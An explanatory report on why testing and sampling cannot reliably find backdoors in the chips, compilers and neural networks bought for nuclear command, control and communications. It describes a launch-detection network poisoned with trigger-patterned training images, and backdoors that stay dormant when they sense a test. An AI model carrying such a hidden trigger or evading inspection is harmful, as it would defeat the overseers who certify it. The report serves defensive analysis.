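# Limits of Inspecting Bought Chips, Compilers and Neural Networks for Hidden Backdoors in Nuclear Command Systems

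## What a hidden backdoor is and which bought parts could carry one

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, equipment and procedures through which a country's leader learns of an attack, decides how to respond and gets orders to nuclear forces. States build these systems partly from bought components, including processors, circuit boards, operating systems and, more recently, software that has learned its behaviour from data. Any of these could contain a backdoor, a hidden function that gives whoever planted it control without the owner's knowledge. Someone has to certify each part before it goes into service, but a part with a well-made backdoor works as advertised until the backdoor is activated.

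### A chip with one secret number

Suppose a chip's only job is to check whether messages are genuine. It receives each message with a 64-bit code (a string of 64 ones and zeros), calculates what the code should be, compares the two codes and outputs "valid" or "invalid". Someone could add about a hundred logic gates that make the chip output "valid" whenever it receives one secret code, whatever the message. That code is the trigger, the input or condition that activates a backdoor. The false approval is the payload, which is what the backdoor does once triggered. This backdoor is a hardware Trojan, the term for any backdoor or sabotage built into a chip's circuits.

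The chip gives the right answer on every input except the secret code, which is one of 2^64 possible codes, or about 18 billion billion. A tester trying a billion codes per second would need about 585 years to try them all. A day of testing random codes at that speed would have roughly one chance in 200,000 of finding the secret one.

A backdoor can also be added without touching the chip. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into the machine code a processor runs. A sabotaged compiler could add the secret comparison during translation, and a reviewer who read every line of the source would find nothing wrong. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 that such a compiler could also insert the backdoor into later versions of itself. A saboteur could also hide a backdoor in a neural network, whose behaviour comes from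 millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that a training process adjusts on examples. Someone who trains a network to spot missile launches in infrared pictures could mix in pictures with a small added pattern, all labelled "no launch", and the finished network would ignore any launch that carried the pattern. This backdoor would not appear in any line of code, and theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors of this kind escape every scan that could finish in a reasonable time.

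### Where the bought parts sit

The Pentagon divides NC3 into five functions, which *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists as situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. More than 250 components carry out these functions, from satellites and radars to airborne command posts and ordinary phone lines. The whole system must satisfy what planners call the always/never rule. A launch order from the president must always get through, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate without one. A backdoor could block a presidential order or cause an unauthorized launch or detonation.

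Early warning comes first. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars then track the missile. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), processors search the data for signs of a launch and automatically send an alert once the readings pass a preset threshold, although in the United States two independent kinds of sensor must both detect the threat. A payload at this stage could erase a real launch from the data or add a false one. Next, decision-support software computes each missile's path, likely impact point and time to target, compares the track with intelligence databases and shows commanders their options.

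Orders travel the other way as emergency action messages, the coded instructions that command posts send to missile silos, bombers and submarines. Cortino and Murphy note that the communication links use both commercial and government infrastructure. American weapons also have a permissive action link, which keeps the weapon locked until someone enters the right release code. The example chip above is a crude version of the devices that check such codes and messages.

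All these places use the same sorts of bought component: processors and circuit boards in ground stations and terminals, operating systems on the machines that run the displays, and compilers used to build every piece of software. This can weaken the rule that two sensors must agree, because a radar and a satellite ground station rely on different physics but may still contain the same model of commercial processor.

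Trained neural networks are the newest purchase, and there is less public evidence about them. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, called AI "central" to modernising NC3 but insisted that human judgement would remain the final authority on nuclear use. Much of the detail is classified, so Saltini and colleagues infer from official documents that AI will serve mainly in warning and decision support. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, expects the same two uses to come first. Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has since described AI integration as part of the current modernisation, according to Salem, in *STRATCOM*. A person who makes the final decision still depends on what the software displays, so the network needs inspecting even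 with a person in charge.

The older equipment's age gave it some protection. The United States built its system piece by piece from the 1950s, when it set up a line of Arctic radars with Canada, and last gave it a major upgrade in the 1980s. Hardwired point-to-point links connected the pieces, and many senior officers believed this isolation kept the cyber threat "fairly minimal", according to the 2021 essay *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*. The replacement will use internet-style networks and far more software. Even in the older system, isolation kept out only attackers who had to get in through a network connection, and it could not stop a backdoor that arrived inside a replacement circuit board.

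### Who could plant one

The Department of Defense Inspector General, in *Air Force Space Command Supply Chain Risk Management of Strategic Capabilities* (2018), defined the supply chain as everything from design and manufacture through packaging, storage and transport to operation, maintenance and disposal. Different people have access to the part at each stage. A designer can add gates to the drawings, which puts them in every copy of the chip. A factory can alter the chip without changing the drawings. A shipper can swap a good board for an altered one, which affects only the boards that shipper handles. Whoever maintains the software can add a backdoor in an update years after the original passed inspection, and whoever trains a neural network, or supplies its training data, can plant the kind of backdoor described in the launch-spotting example.

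Unal and Lewis (2018), researchers at the London policy institute Chatham House, examine these routes for nuclear systems in *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*. They note that software companies often keep backdoors for fixing bugs, and that attackers look for them. They also describe malicious code entering a docked submarine through the equipment that crews use to repair or test it. Contracts create another opening, because they specify digital parts and software that an adversary may compromise while the contract is still running. Most countries buy their chips on the world market, and even Russia, which according to Unal and Lewis long used only domestic computer hardware, had begun importing it.

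Debris from a three-stage rocket that North Korea launched in 2012 contained parts from Britain, the United States and South Korea, most of which sanctions did not restrict. The administration of George W. Bush had already looked into the supply chain of North Korean missiles, and press reports credit the United States with causing some test failures. This shows that at least one nuclear state bought components from its adversaries and that one of those adversaries saw the opportunity for sabotage, but it doesn't show that anyone doctored a part.

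Buyers often don't know who designed and made their parts. When the House Armed Services Committee asked for the inspector general's audit, it complained that the Pentagon relied on assurances from its main contractors, who relied on subcontractors.

### Why sabotage is not just another fault

In 2010, launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear-armed missiles for an hour. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* attributes the failure to a badly installed circuit card. As is typical of accidents, it happened on an ordinary day, the crews noticed it, and technicians could trace its cause.

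A saboteur who wanted the same effect would make it appear only when it mattered. Unal and Lewis describe malicious code that stays inactive until a particular condition is met, such as the arrival of a launch order, and warn that the victim may not discover it for years, or ever. They say compromised chips can leak data while appearing to work, corrupt the data inside them, or stop working.

Suppose a chip gives wrong answers on a fraction p of all inputs, and a tester tries n inputs at random. The chance that every answer is correct is (1 − p)^n. If an accidental defect affects one input in a thousand, 10,000 tests have about a one in 22,000 chance of missing it. For the secret 64-bit code, p is so small that even 10 million tests would almost certainly miss it. A saboteur who knows which inputs the tester will use can pick a trigger that is not among them, so those tests cannot find it.

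Accidental faults also tend to be scattered. One solder joint fails while its neighbour holds, which is why engineers install spares. But if a chip's design contains a backdoor, a spare chip of the same design contains it too.

A planted backdoor, unlike an accidental fault, can also be used to make a government doubt its own weapons. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* describes a hypothetical crisis in which one state tells a rival that it has planted malicious code or hardware in the rival's missiles and bombers, gives enough clues for the rival to find a few examples, and says there are many more. The claim might be mostly bluff, but a government that could not reliably inspect the rest would have to act without knowing which of its weapons worked.

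### What officials have put in writing

The clearest official statement is a single sentence in the US Energy Department's *Justification Memo DOE O 452.4B*. The department, which designs and builds American warheads, wrote that certain unnamed organisations were trying to get "malicious software and/or components" into the supply chain for nuclear weapons, which could alter how a weapon functions and "possibly cause DAU". DAU, or denial of authorized use, is any unauthorised act that would stop a weapon from working when the president orders its use, so the memo is mainly about the "always" half of the rule. The memo is undated, but the order in its title dates from January 2010 and was replaced in August 2015 by *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2015). The department attributed its concern to "recent events" without identifying them, and its statement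 does not show that any attempt succeeded.

The memo's concern is still current. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), in force since August, requires the department and its contractors to protect against components "with malicious content that could override or degrade" a weapon's functions or the controls on its use. They must also assess whether weapon systems and their code "have been subverted or corrupted". The 2024 version had nearly the same wording. One research goal in the current order is to develop efficient ways to detect subversion, which suggests the department does not think it has them yet.

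The best public evidence on the command system itself is the inspector general's audit of the satellites that watch for missile launches. Air Force Space Command, which was buying the satellites, had not identified all the critical components and their suppliers. It did not always require that custom chips come from accredited suppliers, and its testing fell short of Pentagon policy. A more limited review of three other systems, including the terminals that would carry nuclear orders by satellite, raised similar concerns. The auditors concluded that an adversary had an opportunity to plant an unwanted function. In Breaking Defense's *Adversaries Could Have Fiddled With US Satellites* (2018), defence analyst Todd Harrison cautioned that skipped procedures do not by themselves mean that anyone compromised the system.

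### What every inspection needs, and the two ways it can fail

An inspector with black-box access can only feed in inputs and watch the outputs, as in the 585-year test. White-box access also lets the inspector examine a chip's layout, a program's code or a network's weights. Owners do not always get white-box access. American testers of weapon systems have sometimes had to do without a thorough review because they could not see a supplier's proprietary software. Inspecting a chip closely enough can destroy it, in which case the chip that goes into service is not the one the engineer cleared.

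Access is of limited use without a reference, or golden copy, which is a chip, design file or model known to be clean. It can be hard to be sure the reference is clean. If it came from the same factory as the suspect chip, both may carry the same backdoor, and the two will match. A neural network may have no reference, since two untampered training runs on the same data can produce different weights.

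The inspector then needs a rule, fixed in advance, for how much difference is too much. Even clean chips vary slightly in speed and power consumption, and a small Trojan may change these by less than the normal variation. Wherever the inspector sets the limit, the test can pass a component that contains a backdoor (a miss) or reject a clean one (a false alarm). Changing the limit to make one error less likely makes the other more likely, unless the measurement also improves.

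Suppose somebody has swapped ten chips in a delivery of 10,000 for doctored copies. The inspector's check misses 10 per cent of doctored chips and wrongly flags 2 per cent of good ones. On average it will flag nine of the ten doctored chips, along with about 200 good ones. Some 96 per cent of the flagged chips are therefore good, so the engineers who take them apart will mostly find nothing and will tend to look less carefully. The remaining doctored chip goes into service with a certificate. Whether that is tolerable depends on the standard, and American rules express the acceptable risk of accidental nuclear detonation in chances per billion.

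The example also assumes both error rates, which are hard to get in practice. Unal and Lewis concede that nobody can readily quantify the likelihood of such an attack, so the "ten in 10,000" is a guess. The miss probability is even harder to estimate. Researchers measure it by planting backdoors and counting how many the check misses, but the figure that matters is for a backdoor designed to evade the check by someone who has studied it.

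## The assurance standard that nuclear command sets

The number of missed backdoors a certifier can tolerate depends on what the certifier has to show. The United States has published more about this than any other nuclear state, and most of its rules specify who checks what and how independent the checker must be. A few give numbers, including the well-known one in a billion, but those numbers apply to weapon accidents.

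### Four standards for weapons

Nuclear surety is the American term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control. The Pentagon drew up four surety standards in 1960 and did not change their substance until it reissued them, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*. The current text, the department's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), calls for measures to prevent a nuclear yield from a weapon in an accident; deliberate arming, launch or release without orders; inadvertent arming, launch or release; and unauthorised access or action, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss or unauthorised launch of a weapon.

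The digital wording is new; the old fourth standard required only "adequate security". The department defines digital means to include access through hardware, software and firmware (software stored in a device that runs below the operating system), so a backdoor in a bought circuit board now clearly falls within the standard.

The certifier need not be certain, because the glossary defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event and states that this "does not imply absolute assurance that the event will not occur." The department sets no threshold for how small the possibility must be.

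The standards also leave out much of this subject. They apply to a nuclear weapon, the missile or aircraft that delivers it, and the supporting equipment. For nuclear command and control, the department refers readers to a separate, classified directive. All four standards belong to the "never" half of the always/never rule, so a backdoor that silently blocked a presidential order would violate none of them. The department's general definition of surety does mention "degradation of weapon effectiveness", and the Energy Department's order on use control covers denial of authorized use, but only for the weapons themselves.

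### How the Air Force looks for sabotage in software

The most detailed public instructions for a certifier are the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), revised in 2022. They are still based on the old four standards, because the 2024 instruction keeps existing service rules in force until each service revises them. The Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) announced that a new version was due later that year.

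The manual is organised around critical signals, the messages that move a weapon towards use or make it safe again. The office buying a system must trace each critical signal from the human action that starts it to the function it activates, and list every component on the way with the harm it could do. If a component only relays an encrypted signal that it can neither interpret nor usefully alter, the Air Force treats it as having no effect on safety. Software that can create, change or validate a critical signal gets the strictest treatment, the nuclear safety cross-check analysis, and so does anything sharing its memory.

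In a cross-check analysis, a separate team looks for deliberate errors, whereas the Air Force's other software evaluations assume that errors are accidental. The team must come from a different company or a distant part of the government. Its members sign non-disclosure agreements and may not join the developer's team for at least three years. They get their own copies of the compiler and other tools from the original suppliers, and they write their own test procedures, which they keep secret from the developers. Their defect reports must not reveal which procedure found the defect. This secrecy makes it harder for a saboteur to learn the tests and choose a trigger outside them, the problem described in the previous section. If the team suspects sabotage, it reports straight to the Air Force's nuclear safety office. Finally, it should compile the source code itself and compare the result,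 bit for bit, with the program the developer delivered.

That last step cannot detect a backdoor that the compiler adds. The team and the developer should use the same compiler, so both copies would contain the backdoor and still match. A match shows only that this compiler produces the delivered program from this source. The Air Force does not certify compilers. It tells developers to buy them blind, so that the seller cannot know that the customer builds nuclear weapon software. This protects against a seller who would tamper with one customer's copy, but not against a backdoor in every copy sold.

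Commercial software is allowed only if its source code is available and the developer has fully reviewed it, except for certain real-time operating systems that meet separate requirements. Commercial processors come without source code. Trained neural networks pose a similar problem because the Air Force wants all source code to be "intelligible and easily audited", and a reviewer can't audit millions of weights line by line. A network on a critical signal path therefore seems unlikely to meet this standard.

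The Air Force criteria would not apply to most of the neural networks that officials expect to buy. The criteria cover software that handles the targeting, arming, launch, release, authorisation or monitoring of a weapon. A program that picks out missile launches in satellite data does none of those things, so the strictest public software rules do not clearly apply where AI is likely to be used first.

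The criteria also treat failure to act as a question of reliability. The Air Force does not count it as a safety concern if the software fails to pass on an operator's launch command, but it does if the software fails to pass on the command that makes a weapon safe.

Some of the design rules would limit a backdoor that the analysis missed. Software may issue the final, irreversible signal only after two distinct human actions. It may not store the weapon's pre-arming pattern in directly usable form, and may assemble it only after an operator acts. A saboteur who controlled the program would still lack part of what the program needs to send.

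### What Congress asks of the command system

For the command system, the main public requirement is a yearly report. Under section 499 of Title 10 of the US Code, the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command must jointly assess whether nuclear command and control could keep operating through a cyber attack by Russia, China or another attacker. Each must state a "degree of confidence" that the deterrent would hold up against a top-tier attacker, and together they must explain the technical basis for their conclusions. The law does not set a minimum level of confidence.

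Pentagon leaders must also brief Congress every quarter on intrusions and anomalies they have identified, but a dormant backdoor gives them nothing to identify. Both duties run until the end of 2032.

The first assessment is classified, but Breaking Defense (2020) reported that it had worried Congress. Lawmakers then gave the Pentagon until October 2021 to produce a plan for acting on the assessment's findings, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. They have since ordered a cross-service team to strengthen the cyber defence of these networks, on the principle that no device should be trusted merely because it is inside the network.

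Congress has also restricted who may supply the system. The defence act for fiscal 2018, whose text CustomsMobile reprints, barred the Pentagon from buying equipment for nuclear command, missile warning or homeland missile defence if it relies substantially on telecommunications gear from the Chinese companies Huawei or ZTE. The ban, which took effect in December 2018, also covers telecommunications gear from any company that the Secretary of Defense reasonably believes the Chinese or Russian government owns, controls or is otherwise connected to. The Secretary may waive the ban case by case, for a single one-year period, after certifying that safeguards are in place and the equipment is being phased out.

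A ban of this kind spares inspectors the hard job of finding backdoors in the banned equipment, but it identifies that equipment by its maker. A chip from an American firm can still carry a backdoor added at a contract factory. The ban also covers only telecommunications equipment, so it leaves out most processors and compilers. The same act therefore ordered a review of supply-chain weaknesses in every nuclear weapon and nuclear command program by the end of 2019. The Secretary could skip a program by certifying that its known weaknesses had minimal consequences, even though a review might have found others.

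The act that Congress passed in December 2024 declares it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The three safeguards it lists are the working of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that humans must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. A network that accepted a forged order because of a hidden trigger would compromise the second safeguard and violate the policy, but the act does not specify how a certifier should check for such triggers.

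Lawmakers were working on further legislation in 2026. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) described the versions of the bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October.

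Other nuclear states publish much less. In 2022 Britain and France joined the United States in promising to keep human control over actions critical to nuclear use, and in 2024 China's leader agreed with the American president that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain also publishes its defence nuclear safety regulations, which deal mainly with accidents. Russia's published doctrine reserves the decision to its president, and India and Pakistan have named the bodies that would authorise use. None of these six states is known to publish criteria for inspecting bought components comparable to the Air Force's.

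### What reviewers have found

The rules assume that somebody knows which components are in the system, but outside reviewers have repeatedly doubted that anyone does. According to *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM Force* (Borja, 2020), President Obama ordered a cyber assessment of the land-based missiles in 2010, and the assessment's conclusions remain classified. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that nobody had carried out a full cyber inspection of the rest of the arsenal. In 2017 the board called for the "immediate establishment" of a program to certify nuclear forces and their command system against cyber attack, and it explicitly included the supply chain, insiders and physical sabotage.

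Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported in 2018 that testers using fairly simple tools had taken control of weapon systems and worked largely undetected. The report did not name the systems, but according to Borja, the GAO team confirmed that they included nuclear ones. The testers exploited poor passwords and unencrypted links, which are much easier to find than a planted circuit.

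The GAO later reviewed the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that builds the warheads. According to HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*, the GAO found in 2023 that after several years the agency was still in the early stages of listing the digital systems that might be vulnerable. The agency estimated that its sites could hold hundreds of thousands of systems in manufacturing equipment and industrial controls, and each site was assessing one as a learning exercise. It had no estimate of how many digital parts were inside weapons or in contact with them, and was still writing a formal definition of such parts.

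Agency officials said that today's warheads are old and generally contain little vulnerable technology. But newer designs, due to enter the stockpile after 2030, may contain more.

### Where one in a billion comes from

People quote the Walske criteria as the nuclear standard. In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee through which the Pentagon dealt with the civilian agency that built the bombs, set limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation. Under normal conditions the limit is one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In an abnormal environment, such as a fire or a plane crash, it is one in a million per accident. A related limit requires that if the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT be no more than one in a million. The Pentagon writes such limits into the requirements for individual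 weapons.

The two main limits cap the chance that the weapon's own parts malfunction and detonate it before it receives the signals that enable and arm it. A sabotaged command system could supply those signals, and the weapon would then be working as designed. A certifier therefore cannot use the criteria to determine how reliable a command terminal must be, or what probability of a doctored chip inside it is acceptable.

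None of the public rules described above gives a number for either. The closest is the Air Force's requirement that each program's developers define the highest acceptable rate of recoverable faults affecting critical signals. The classified directive may contain a number for command systems. Without a public number, one in a billion is a useful yardstick for how demanding nuclear safety can be and a quick way to see what testing can do.

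### Why testing cannot get there

As the previous section showed, a component that fails on a fraction p of inputs has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n random tests. After n clean tests, the tester wants the largest p that is still believable, and by convention draws the line where a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

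p ≈ 3/n.

After n clean tests, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A thousand clean tests support a claim of no more than three failures in a thousand. To support a claim of one in a billion, the tester needs three billion clean tests, which take about 95 years at one a second. A single failure raises the number of tests required.

For equipment that runs continuously, the natural unit is an hour of operation, and the testing required becomes even less practical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA engineers Ricky Butler and George Finelli, works through the calculation for the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take 34 years even with 10,000 copies running at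 once.

Developers can write several versions of a program separately and let them vote. The calculated gain in reliability is enormous if the versions fail independently. But to show this, a tester has to observe how often they fail together, which at such high reliability levels takes as long as testing a single program.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by calculating how much confidence a failure-free record justifies. They start by treating all values of the failure rate λ as equally plausible. After the system runs for t hours without failure, the updated belief about λ has density t·e^(−λt). The chance of surviving another x hours is the average of e^(−λx) over that belief, which is t/(t + x). When x equals t, this is one half, so a system that has run for a year without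 failure has an even chance of surviving the next year. For the chance of failure in the next hour to fall to one in a billion, t must be about a billion hours.

Strong prior grounds for confidence can support a stronger claim than testing alone, but most of the confidence then comes from those grounds. Littlewood and Strigini examined the usual grounds, such as a good development process and the track record of similar products, and judged that none could provide the remaining confidence required.

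Weapon designers justify their claim of one in a billion by reasoning about barriers placed in series, such as a switch that stays open until it receives a unique pattern and a part that fails early in a fire and leaves the weapon dead. If three barriers each fail once in a thousand and fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion. About 3,000 tests without a failure support the figure for each barrier, and physics gives some reason to believe that the barriers fail independently in a fire. Software is harder to divide into independent barriers, and Epifanovskaya (2022), in *When Software Bugs Go Nuclear*, argues that ordinary software testing cannot meet the Walske criteria. Testing a program with four 32-bit inputs completely would take about 10^28 years at a thousand cases a second. She wants designers to write the software so that engineers can prove properties of it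 mathematically.

### A trigger the enemy chose

Suppose the tester somehow finds the 95 years. The result still says nothing about a backdoor.

The doctored message-checking chip from the previous section goes wrong on only one secret code, so its error rate on random codes is about 18 billion times lower than a one-in-a-billion limit allows. Even a perfect measurement would confirm that the chip meets the limit.

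A component's failure rate is the total probability of the inputs that make it fail. Random tests estimate that rate using the tester's assumptions about which inputs are likely. An enemy who sends the secret code that triggers a backdoor makes that input certain, so the failure rate becomes 1. If there is a one in a hundred chance that an enemy will ever send the code, the chance that the backdoor will make the chip fail is also about one in a hundred, whatever the test results. That chance depends on a foreign government's access and intentions, so no number of tests on the chip can estimate it.

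A trigger can also be any sign that the test is over. Epifanovskaya points to WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017. It tried to contact an unregistered internet address and went dormant if it got an answer, which she explains as a way of detecting the simulated machines on which analysts study malware. American flight tests offer a similar clue. The test version of a weapon has sensors in place of the nuclear explosive, and altered circuitry, so malicious code could detect the difference and stay dormant. The Pentagon and the Energy Department also fly a few versions much closer to the real weapon, but these lack the sensors and so return little data. Epifanovskaya proposes building the sensors permanently into every weapon, so that tested and deployed weapons are the same. That would remove one clue, but it would not stop a backdoor that waits for a coded message.

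The 3/n rule applies to inspection methods as well as to chips. If researchers plant 100 backdoors and a method finds them all, its miss probability could still be as high as 3 per cent. To lower that bound to one in a million, the method would have to find all of three million planted backdoors, and even then the bound would hold only for backdoors like the planted ones. Random testing gives its full statistical assurance only when somebody has doctored some of the chips in a delivery and cannot know which ones the inspector will pick.

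## How many chips in a lot to cut open

A certifier who receives a lot, meaning a batch of chips bought and accepted together, can draw chips at random and take them apart layer by layer, so that a saboteur can't predict which ones will be inspected. This destructive inspection ruins every chip it examines, so opening the whole lot would leave none to install. According to *SCARF* (2024), time and cost also limit the method to random samples.

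### Counting the ways to miss

Suppose a lot holds N chips, D of them altered, and the inspector opens n chosen at random. Assume for now that the inspector always recognises an altered chip once it is open. The lot then passes only if all n chips happen to be clean. The chance of that is the number of all-clean samples divided by the number of possible samples:

miss probability = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

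C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If two of five chips are altered and the inspector opens two, there are ten possible pairs. Three of them contain only clean chips, so the probability of missing both altered chips is 3 in 10.

Finding n from this formula takes trial and error, so inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that states have not diverted nuclear material, use a shortcut. Each altered item escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If the escapes were independent, all D would escape with probability (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to the wanted miss probability β and solving for n gives

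n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D)).

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*, date the shortcut to the early 1990s, when inspectors needed a method they could work out on a hand-held calculator. The shortcut calls for slightly more samples than necessary. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact calculation saves at most three samples in any case that matters for safeguards.

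For a lot of 1,000 chips with ten altered, the shortcut gives 259 chips for a 5 per cent miss probability, and the exact formula gives 258. The exact results for other cases are:

| Lot of 1,000 chips | 100 altered | 10 altered | 1 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss probability after opening 50 | 0.4% | 60% | 95% |
| Chips to open for a 5% miss probability | 29 | 258 | 950 |
| Chips to open for a one-in-a-million miss probability | 123 | 746 | 1,000 |
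| Chips to open for certainty | 901 | 991 | 1,000 |

To reduce the chance of missing all ten altered chips in a lot of 1,000 to one in a million, the inspector must destroy 746 and keep 254. If only one chip is altered, opening 999 still leaves a one in a thousand chance that the remaining chip is the altered one, so the inspector can reach one in a million only by destroying the whole lot.

Buying a bigger lot doesn't help by itself. The fraction to destroy depends almost entirely on D and β, so a 95 per cent chance of catching ten altered chips costs about 26 per cent of the lot whether it holds 1,000 chips or 100,000. Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015), in *TPAD*, did the sum for a 99 per cent chance of detection. With 50 altered chips in 100,000, they put the loss at 8 per cent of the batch. With five in 10,000 it was 58 per cent, and with one in 10,000 it was 99 per cent. (The formula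 gives nearer 9 and 60 per cent for the first two.)

The sample size therefore depends mainly on D. A bomb needs a certain mass of material, so the IAEA sets D to the number of items a state would have to divert to collect roughly that mass. A chip inspector has no such minimum to work from, because one altered chip in the right terminal may be enough.

American weapon testers use the same formula with a much looser target. Darby (2010), in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability*, a study for Sandia National Laboratories, calculated that 90 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of a stockpile works requires testing 37 weapons out of 100, or 44 out of 1,000. An older Sandia method had given only 32 out of 100, because it implicitly counted one defective weapon too many. If 44 chips from the lot of 1,000 were cut open and all were clean, that would be good evidence that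 fewer than fifty had been altered. That may be acceptable for faults that come from ageing or poor workmanship, but a saboteur who needed to alter only ten chips could easily escape detection.

### Altered masks, mixed lots and swapped chips

A factory prints each layer of a chip through a mask, a stencil that carries the layer's pattern. If somebody alters the masks or the design files behind them, every chip in the lot contains the change, including the first one the inspector opens. Wu and colleagues therefore consider a few chips enough. They expect most tampering by chip-design software to affect the whole lot, since the software's output goes into every copy. Opening 50 chips instead of five adds almost nothing, because detection depends on whether the inspector can recognise the change.

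A factory can also run two sets of masks. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) gives the example of a foundry that makes a batch of smart cards for bank log-ins and uses a separate mask to put a Trojan into a small part of the batch. The gain could justify the cost of the extra mask, for instance if the Trojan interfered with military operations. The foundry need not record which chips it altered, because an attack could later take effect in all of them at once. A dishonest distributor could get a similar result more cheaply by mixing a few doctored chips in with good ones. The sampling table applies to mixed lots like these.

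A saboteur who alters only a few chips is also less likely to reach the target. Suppose 20 chips, drawn at random from the lot of 1,000, go into command terminals. If ten chips in the lot are altered, the chance that at least one ends up in a terminal is 18 per cent. If the inspector first opens 50 of the other 980, the chance that the lot passes and an altered chip still reaches a terminal falls to 11.5 per cent. Opening 258 brings it down to about 1 per cent. With a single altered chip, the chance is 2 per cent however many of the other 980 the inspector opens, because those inspections can't find a chip that is among the 20. Random selection limits the danger from a lone altered chip, because nobody can steer it to a particular terminal.

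Someone with a key to the storeroom can get around sampling by swapping one chip after the lot has passed. Every chip was clean when the inspector drew the sample, so the result was correct at the time. No sample size can detect a later swap.

### When every examination has the same blind spot

The figures so far assume that the inspector recognises every altered chip. Suppose the examination misses an altered chip 10 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, as when a tired analyst overlooks one photograph, opening more chips quickly lowers the chance of missing the alteration. If altered masks have changed every chip in the lot, the inspector who opens six would miss all of them only once in a million times (0.1^6).

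But the 10 per cent may instead be the chance that the saboteur picked a change the method cannot show. In that case all six chips pass together, and the miss probability stays at 10 per cent even if inspectors open a thousand. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) examines Trojans hidden inside standard cells, the stock logic blocks from which engineers assemble most digital chips. If an altered cell looks ordinary under the inspector's microscope, it will look ordinary in every chip of the sample. Similarly, if the reference copy contains the same alteration, every altered chip will match it.

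Shared errors matter in a mixed lot too. If ten of 1,000 chips are altered and the inspector opens 258, the chance of missing all ten is 5 per cent with a perfect examination. It is about 7 per cent with independent 10 per cent errors, and 14.5 per cent if those errors are shared (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05). If the inspector opened all 1,000 chips, the chance would be one in ten billion with independent errors but still 10 per cent with shared errors.

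Ordinary quality testing runs into the same problem. *Destructive Physical Analysis (DPA) of Electronic Components* (Lilani, Devaney and colleagues, 2025), a primer hosted by NASA, shows a transistor whose lid had a hole burned through it by the laser that marked the part. The transistor passed a leak test, then corroded inside and failed in use. A thousand parts from the same marking machine could all have this defect and still pass that test.

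The IAEA uses three different methods to detect diversion. Lee and colleagues describe one check for items missing most of their material, another for partial losses and a third, more precise one for very small losses. The agency multiplies the three miss probabilities to get the chance that a diversion escapes all the checks. This is reasonable if the methods fail for unrelated reasons. A chip inspector who wants to multiply miss probabilities in the same way needs a second examination that works on a different physical principle, preferably with a reference from another source. A second laboratory with the same type of microscope and the same design files would mostly repeat the first laboratory's errors.

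### What the standards ask for

The American military's standard for cutting parts open, MIL-STD-1580 (*Destructive Physical Analysis for Electronic, Electromagnetic, and Electromechanical Parts*), includes criteria for accepting or rejecting the production lot the samples came from. Lilani and colleagues give the sample size as 2 per cent of the lot or five parts, whichever is greater, up to 30. They recommend doubling the sample for parts not on the military's lists of qualified products. Programmes can get approval to use fewer when parts are expensive or scarce, and the most common sample is one to five parts.

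The 2 per cent rule means cutting open 20 chips from the lot of 1,000. If ten chips in the lot are altered, a sample of 20 misses them all 82 per cent of the time, and a sample of five misses them all 95 per cent of the time.

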